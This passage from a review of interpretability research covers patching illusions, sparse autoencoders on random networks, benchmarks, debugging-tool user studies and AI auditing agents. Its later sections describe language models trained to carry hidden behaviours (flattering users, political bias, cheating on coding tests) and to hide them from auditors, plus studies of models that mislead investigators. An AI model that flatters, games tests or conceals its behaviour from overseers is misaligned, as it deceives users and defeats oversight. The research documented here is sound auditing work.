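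Researchers can detect self-repair by measuring how much each later layer contributes before and after an ablation, or by removing the suspected backups together with the original component. Neither test fully settles which component is "responsible" for the answer, because the backup compensates only after the network has been damaged.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Self-repair makes an important component look unimportant, and patching can make an irrelevant one look important. This happens particularly when researchers patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component, which they do because networks often represent a concept as a direction spread over many neurons.

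Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how such a patch can go wrong. The simplest case needs only an activation with two numbers, which we can draw as a point on a sheet of paper:

- The first number is "disconnected". It differs between prompts, but later layers ignore it.
- The second number is "dormant". It is 0 for every normal prompt, but later layers would respond if it changed.

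Suppose prompt A gives the activation (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). A therefore lies to the right of the centre and B to the left. Now draw a diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Patching from A into B along this diagonal slides B's point parallel to it until the point is as far along the diagonal as A's. In symbols,

patched activation = B + ((A − B) · v) × v

where v is the direction of the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). A − B is (2, 0), and its dot product with v is 1.41. Multiplying v by 1.41 gives (1, 1), and adding this to B gives (0, 1). The patched point lies directly above the centre, where no normal prompt ever puts it.

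| What the patch copies from A into B | Resulting activation | What later layers respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Position along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect, because it combines the disconnected number, which differs between the prompts, with the dormant number, which can influence the output. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the network stores the concept along the diagonal, although the network doesn't use this activation for the task.

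Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that carries information to the name movers about whether the repeated name came first or second. To find it, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer as intended. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

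| What the patch replaces | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP, the effect mostly disappears when the researchers remove the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly favors the right answer. This illusion can easily arise in an MLP because many dimensions of its activations can't affect its output. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream only 768 numbers wide, so at least three-quarters of its activation dimensions have no effect.

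The direction worked on sentences with new names, places and templates, so it wasn't just a result of overfitting. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect. They also connect the illusion to earlier evidence that researchers can edit a fact by changing layers that don't seem to store it. Changing an answer at some point in the network is therefore weak evidence that the network normally produces the answer there.

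### Are these really illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the dormant pathways as a real part of how the network represents information, and they argue that the evidence is weak.

Wu and colleagues' first objection concerns Makelov and colleagues' toy network. For an input x, its three hidden activations are x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it always equals x. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of this unit's direction and patch again, the output is only 1.8. This test would therefore reject a direction that both teams accept.

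The objection depends on whether the direction is rescaled after its disconnected part is removed. The removal leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the original direction. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line that this part spans, which means rescaling it to a length of 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here the patched activations become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, and the third unit passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because a single output depends on only one direction and both patches end up using it, so this toy network can't show whether the test works.

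Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also warn that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the model's behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that GPT-2 spreads the signal over several components, so three components with an effect of nearly 50% each would together change the answer.

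Makelov and colleagues trained each factual-recall direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may just force one particular answer and wouldn't generalise to other facts.

The two teams largely agree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the position signal in the residual stream, not in the MLP. A researcher who compares the trained direction with the whole component and counts how often the answer changes would reach the right conclusion without having to decide what counts as an illusion.

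### Plausible features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find the directions that a network uses. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its features should look much worse than those of a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several randomised versions. As a control, they also gave every occurrence of a token in a trained model a new random embedding, so that the input contained no consistent information.

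The features were scored with a standard automatic method. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones where the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

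| Measure | Does it separate trained from random models? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the automatic descriptions | Often not, especially in larger models |
| Accuracy of the reconstructed activations | Often not |
| Loss with reconstructed activations | Not usable, since a random model's loss is very poor anyway |
| Variety of tokens that activate a feature | Yes |

The last measure is the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

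High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because entropy was also consistently high in the control, whose features had no clear meaning. A useful feature needs both a variety of tokens that activate it and a description that predicts its activity.

The result doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, and an autoencoder may describe this simple structure correctly. Heap and colleagues also point to contrary results. Earlier work on one-layer transformers found that description scores separated trained from random models well, and a study of chess found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models. They conclude that a high average score can't by itself show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

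The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recalls a warning from neuroscience, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and a careless statistical analysis appeared to show brain activity. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by applying their tools to random networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

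### Several explanations for one network

Even if a researcher avoids all these errors and finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, another circuit might reproduce it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks to compute Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1, then listed and tested every candidate explanation.

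Searching every subset of components is possible only in tiny networks. Ten hidden units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, which a computer can easily check, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

One team tried starting with a circuit and then interpreting it, and also starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network in interventions, and a single algorithm could match different directions in the network's activations.

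An invented example shows how two algorithms can fit one network. The network should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

first unit = a + b

second unit = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = first unit − 2 × second unit

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | First minus second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher might say that the network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. Another might say that it computes "a or b" (the first unit minus the second) and then subtracts "a and b" (the second unit). The first researcher patches the count, the other patches the "or" signal, and both leave the second unit unchanged. Both correctly predict every result, but they disagree about the network's intermediate steps.

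It's debatable whether this is a problem. In the example, the two explanations are the same arithmetic written in different ways, and either would help an engineer predict or change the output. Wu and colleagues expect a network to have more than one valid high-level description, because linear algebra has no preferred set of directions. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation, which would rule out at least some competing explanations.

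Uniqueness matters more when explanations agree on the tested inputs but would disagree on others. If two circuits reproduce a model's refusal of harmful requests on 100 prompts, a developer who knows about only one of them can't safely predict what the model will do on a new kind of prompt. The small networks don't show how common this is in language models. A function of two Boolean inputs has only four cases, so testing them all can't rule out many rival explanations. Language models have far more varied inputs, which can rule out more rivals, but they also have far more components from which to build them.

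### Scoring methods on common tests

When no correct explanation is known, researchers can at least compare methods on the same tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models, divided into two tracks.

In the circuit track, each method ranks the components or connections that matter for a task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition based on MIB, the organisers build circuits of different sizes from the ranking, measure how faithfully each one reproduces the model's behaviour, and calculate the area under the resulting curve. A method scores well if its small circuits preserve most of the behaviour. The best methods in MIB estimated each component's importance mathematically or trained a mask that switches components on and off.

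The other track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the position of a name. The method has to translate the model's activations into more interpretable features and identify which of them represent the variable. The organisers then change those features and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

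DAS had an advantage because it trains on examples of the variable it has to find, whereas a sparse autoencoder trains without labels. The comparison with neurons counts more against sparse autoencoders, since neurons require no training. The benchmark also can't fully settle the argument about dormant pathways, because it scores methods on how well they control the model's behaviour, and Makelov and colleagues argue that control doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

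In the competition, combining several methods improved the circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Methods with non-linear steps did substantially better at finding variables. But a flexible non-linear method can do some of the computation itself, so its success may reveal less about how the model represents the variable.

Inspection tools can also be tested on practical tasks. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from a model's activations. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on prompts unlike those in the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the task came with the known concept and labelled examples that a probe needs. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful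 for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label.

Some tools look better in tests with known answers, such as Patel and colleagues' 2026 test of automatic annotation. But a method that finds an expected step can still miss an unexpected one.

### Controls for an interpretability study

A random network is one of the most useful controls, but researchers have to choose it carefully. Heap and colleagues found that a trained network was easier to distinguish from one with its original, untrained weights than from one with new random weights of the same average and spread as the trained weights. The network with new random weights is therefore the harder test. If an analysis gives equally convincing results on it, those results can't be evidence of anything the trained network learned.

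Held-out inputs should differ from the original ones in more than wording. Researchers should test a neuron on text from another source, and a trained direction on new names, facts and sentence templates. They should also include inputs on which they expect the component to be inactive, since a list of top examples can't show how often the component responds to something else.

Ablations are more convincing if replacing a component's output with zeros, its average or its values from several other prompts gives similar results. A large effect with zeros but a small one with averages suggests that later layers depend on a constant part of the component's output. Researchers who patch a direction should also patch the whole component and, separately, the direction without its disconnected part.

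Searching through many components produces false discoveries even when each test is sound. If the effects of GPT-2's 144 attention heads were normally distributed noise, about seven would be more than two standard deviations from the average. Repeating the test on new prompts would eliminate most of these, because few heads would be that far from the average by chance both times.

Researchers can write down a prediction before they run an intervention, and it should be specific enough to fail. In Ameisen and colleagues' addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of 91 contradicted the specific prediction of 92, but it would have fitted a vague prediction that the answer would change. Ideally, a rival explanation wouldn't make the same prediction. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would confuse GPT-2, but a rival explanation would predict that too.

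## Do people and AI agents work better with inspection tools?

An inspection tool can be accurate without being useful. A gradient plot may show exactly where training went wrong, but it doesn't help an engineer who never opens it or who misreads it and blames the wrong layer. A detection rate measures only how often the tool's output contains the answer. To find out whether users reach the answer more often or sooner, researchers have to compare people or AI agents working with and without the tool.

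### A trial of UMLAUT with 15 students

UMLAUT checks programs written in Keras, a framework for building neural networks, before training and after every epoch. When a check fails, a web page explains the likely cause and suggests a fix, often with code to copy. Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021), in *UMLAUT*, tested it on people who knew some machine learning but weren't experts. They took a working image classifier of under 35 lines and made two faulty versions of it, with three bugs each:

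| Harm to accuracy | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | No softmax after the last layer | Learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001 |
| Medium | Dropout rate of 80% | No ReLUs |
| Slight | Pixel values left at 0–255 | Validation images taken from the training set |

Fifteen students, 14 of them graduate students, each debugged two programs, one with UMLAUT and one without, and had 15 minutes for each. Schoop and colleagues varied the order of the programs and which one came with the tool. In both conditions, the students had a modern code editor and could search the web.

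Students found an average of 2.8 of the three bugs and fixed 2.5 with UMLAUT, compared with 1.8 found and 1.5 fixed without it. A bug counted as found only if the student named its cause, and partial fixes didn't count. Differences this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004 for each).

The trial is good evidence that clear warnings help students, since each student worked both with and without the tool. But UMLAUT has a check for each of the six bugs, so the trial measured whether people can use the answer when the tool supplies it, not how often the tool supplies it. UMLAUT also works mainly from the program's structure and settings, the input and output data, and the loss and accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about tools that display hidden activations.

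### How often UMLAUT's warnings are right

*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) tested UMLAUT on 100 faulty scripts. UMLAUT reported a problem with the activation functions in every script, but only 26 had one, so its precision for this kind of fault was 26%. It found 8 of the 19 faults in the data and raised 27 false alarms, a precision of 23%. UMLAUT warns of a missing softmax layer in all eight sample results in the paper, and a warning that appears for nearly every program doesn't help find the fault in a particular one.

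Morovati and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but Kim and colleagues also got poor results from UMLAUT on their 22 programs. UMLAUT's average recall was 0.31 for injected faults and 0.07 for real ones, and it named a correct fault in only one of the nine real programs.

These figures don't contradict the student trial, because wrong warnings wasted little of the students' time. They could check a suggestion by retraining the classifier in under a minute. At a precision of 26%, there are about three wrong warnings for every right one. If a model takes a day to train and each warning needs a full run to check, about three days go to wrong warnings for every right one.

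Missed faults may be more harmful than false alarms. One student said that UMLAUT made them less likely to examine code it hadn't flagged, and that without it they felt compelled to read the whole program. That habit would be a problem with real programs, where UMLAUT missed most of the faults.

### Four experts and four interviews

iNNspector is closer to the activation browsers described earlier. Spinner and colleagues argue that widely used tools such as TensorBoard suit many kinds of model but give a shallow view, while specialised research tools go deeper but suit only a few. iNNspector records whole experiments and lets the user move from a graph of related models down to a single neuron. The team demonstrated it on three real use cases and then tried it with four experts. They say that the evaluation proved its effectiveness and usability.

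The iNNspector study, with four participants, is better evidence that experts can use the tool than that it makes them more effective. Four people can reveal many usability problems. If a menu confuses half of all users, there is a 94% chance that it will confuse at least one of the four. But four people are too few to measure a success rate. Even if all four completed a task, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 47%. Showing that experts debug better with iNNspector would also require comparing it with the tools they already use.

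In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked what people do in their ordinary work. Their recruitment survey drew 228 responses, many of them invalid, and they had interviewed four respondents when they published their preliminary findings. All four were academic researchers, and one also had industry experience. They used Comet and Weights & Biases, which log and plot training runs, but some relied more on print statements, data logs and small tests. One had written scripts that put the details of every failure into a table, and another preferred to ask ChatGPT for code and refine it.

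Simple inspection sometimes works. One participant in the study noticed exploding values in a network's middle layers by checking each layer's minimum and maximum, and fixed them with normalization. The interviewees' main complaint was that tools flag a problem without explaining its cause. One wanted a tool that would suggest a lower learning rate or more data when test loss rises. Others distrusted all-purpose tools because too many assumptions are built into them. Four academics can't represent the industry, but their complaint may help explain why UMLAUT's messages worked so well for students. Those messages name a cause and a fix, which users would have to work out for themselves from a plot of activations.

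A chatbot can also suggest causes, but its user has to judge them. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight novices access to ChatGPT and a script with three planted problems. Two solved all three, while others ended up with a model that scored lower than the one they started with. Those who asked specific questions tended to do better than those who asked what was wrong and followed the reply. The script trained a random forest, not a neural network, and the study had no comparison group without ChatGPT.

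### Explanations that don't reveal the fault

Some of the least encouraging evidence comes from tests of input attributions, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a prediction. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge a model after seeing images with its predictions and attributions. Participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right.

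In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to depend on an irrelevant signal, such as a blurred background. Attributions and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective for detecting this dependence when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an irrelevant signal that the model wasn't using.

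Neither study tested activation browsers, and the results apply to them only in part. A highlighted image shows which pixels mattered to the model, and the viewer has to decide whether those pixels should have mattered. A layer full of NaNs or zeros needs much less interpretation. But an activation browser has far more places to look than a single image does, so an unknown fault is probably still hard to find. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) studied people looking for bugs in image models and called for interactive interfaces that guide the user and offer several kinds of explanation.

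### AI agents as users

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses inspection tools, runs them and interprets the results. An early one, MAIA (2024), investigated image models by generating or editing pictures, measuring how a neuron responded, and revising its description of the neuron. Newer agents can use probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, as Barez and colleagues describe.

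Researchers often test such agents with an auditing game, in which they train a hidden behaviour into a model and the auditor has to find it. In a 2025 game with human auditors, three of four teams succeeded. The fourth team had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so the game couldn't show which of the two mattered. Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat because the auditors remember the answer, whereas researchers can restart an agent without that memory as often as they like.

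In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, some versions flatter every user, and others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify the hidden behaviours. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

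| Addition to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening is given, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. Without it, the same three techniques left the agent's success rate at about 35%.

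The value of white-box tools, which read or change activations, depended on how the team trained the model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from chats demonstrating it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The next table shows the average change in the agent's success rate across the five white-box tools, in percentage points.

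| Source of the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Chats | Almost no change | −3.8 |

White-box tools clearly helped in some cases. In the easiest version of a model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of governments, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, the agent found the bias in 14 of 16 runs. But two of the tools that need only text did slightly better, with 15 of 16.

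### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on simpler tests of whether the output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that passed those tests didn't help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

Agents neglect good tools or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the opening of the model's reply, they often picked words the model would probably have used anyway.

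Noisy results also mislead agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. The same happened with a text-only tool that supplied summaries of earlier test conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

Finally, an agent may see the evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for cheating.

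Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their results come mainly from one base model, and all the behaviours were planted. In an earlier experiment they cite, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning was much better at inferring what the training was about than agents that could only send prompts. This shows that access to activations can help, but narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, and the comparison requires the original model.

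Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores the relevant information in a tool's output separately from the agent's success. Its agent looked for planted biases in medical models. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but steering lowered its recovery of age bias by 0.21. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles gave agents no clear gains in practice.

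*Pando* (2026) argues that when white-box tools appear to outperform prompting, the gain may come only from better questioning, not from access to activations. To separate the two, it gives prompting and white-box methods the same budget and the same record of questions and answers, and varies whether the model explains itself truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. White-box access helped only when a tool isolated the features that determined the model's decision. Activations could therefore still help in the most worrying case, when a model misleads its auditors, but most of the tested methods failed even with access to them.

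### Missing comparisons

Debugging research still lacks a trial in which professional engineers look for real silent bugs in large models, with one group given activations and gradients and the other only code and loss curves. The trial should include some programs without bugs, to measure how much time engineers lose to false alarms. AI agents should be tested the same way, because GPT-4's success at finding faults from code doesn't show whether it would have done better with activations.

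None of these studies tests architecture design. A fair trial would give many teams the same starting network and computing budget, let only some of them inspect activations, and compare the networks they produce. With only two teams, one good idea could decide the result.

The auditing games measure only part of mechanistic interpretability, because an agent wins by naming a behaviour and doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind it. A more direct test would compare how well users with and without white-box tools predict the effect of ablating a component or changing the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer to this by measuring how much each tool improves an agent's predictions. It also warns that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally, so researchers need to test both.
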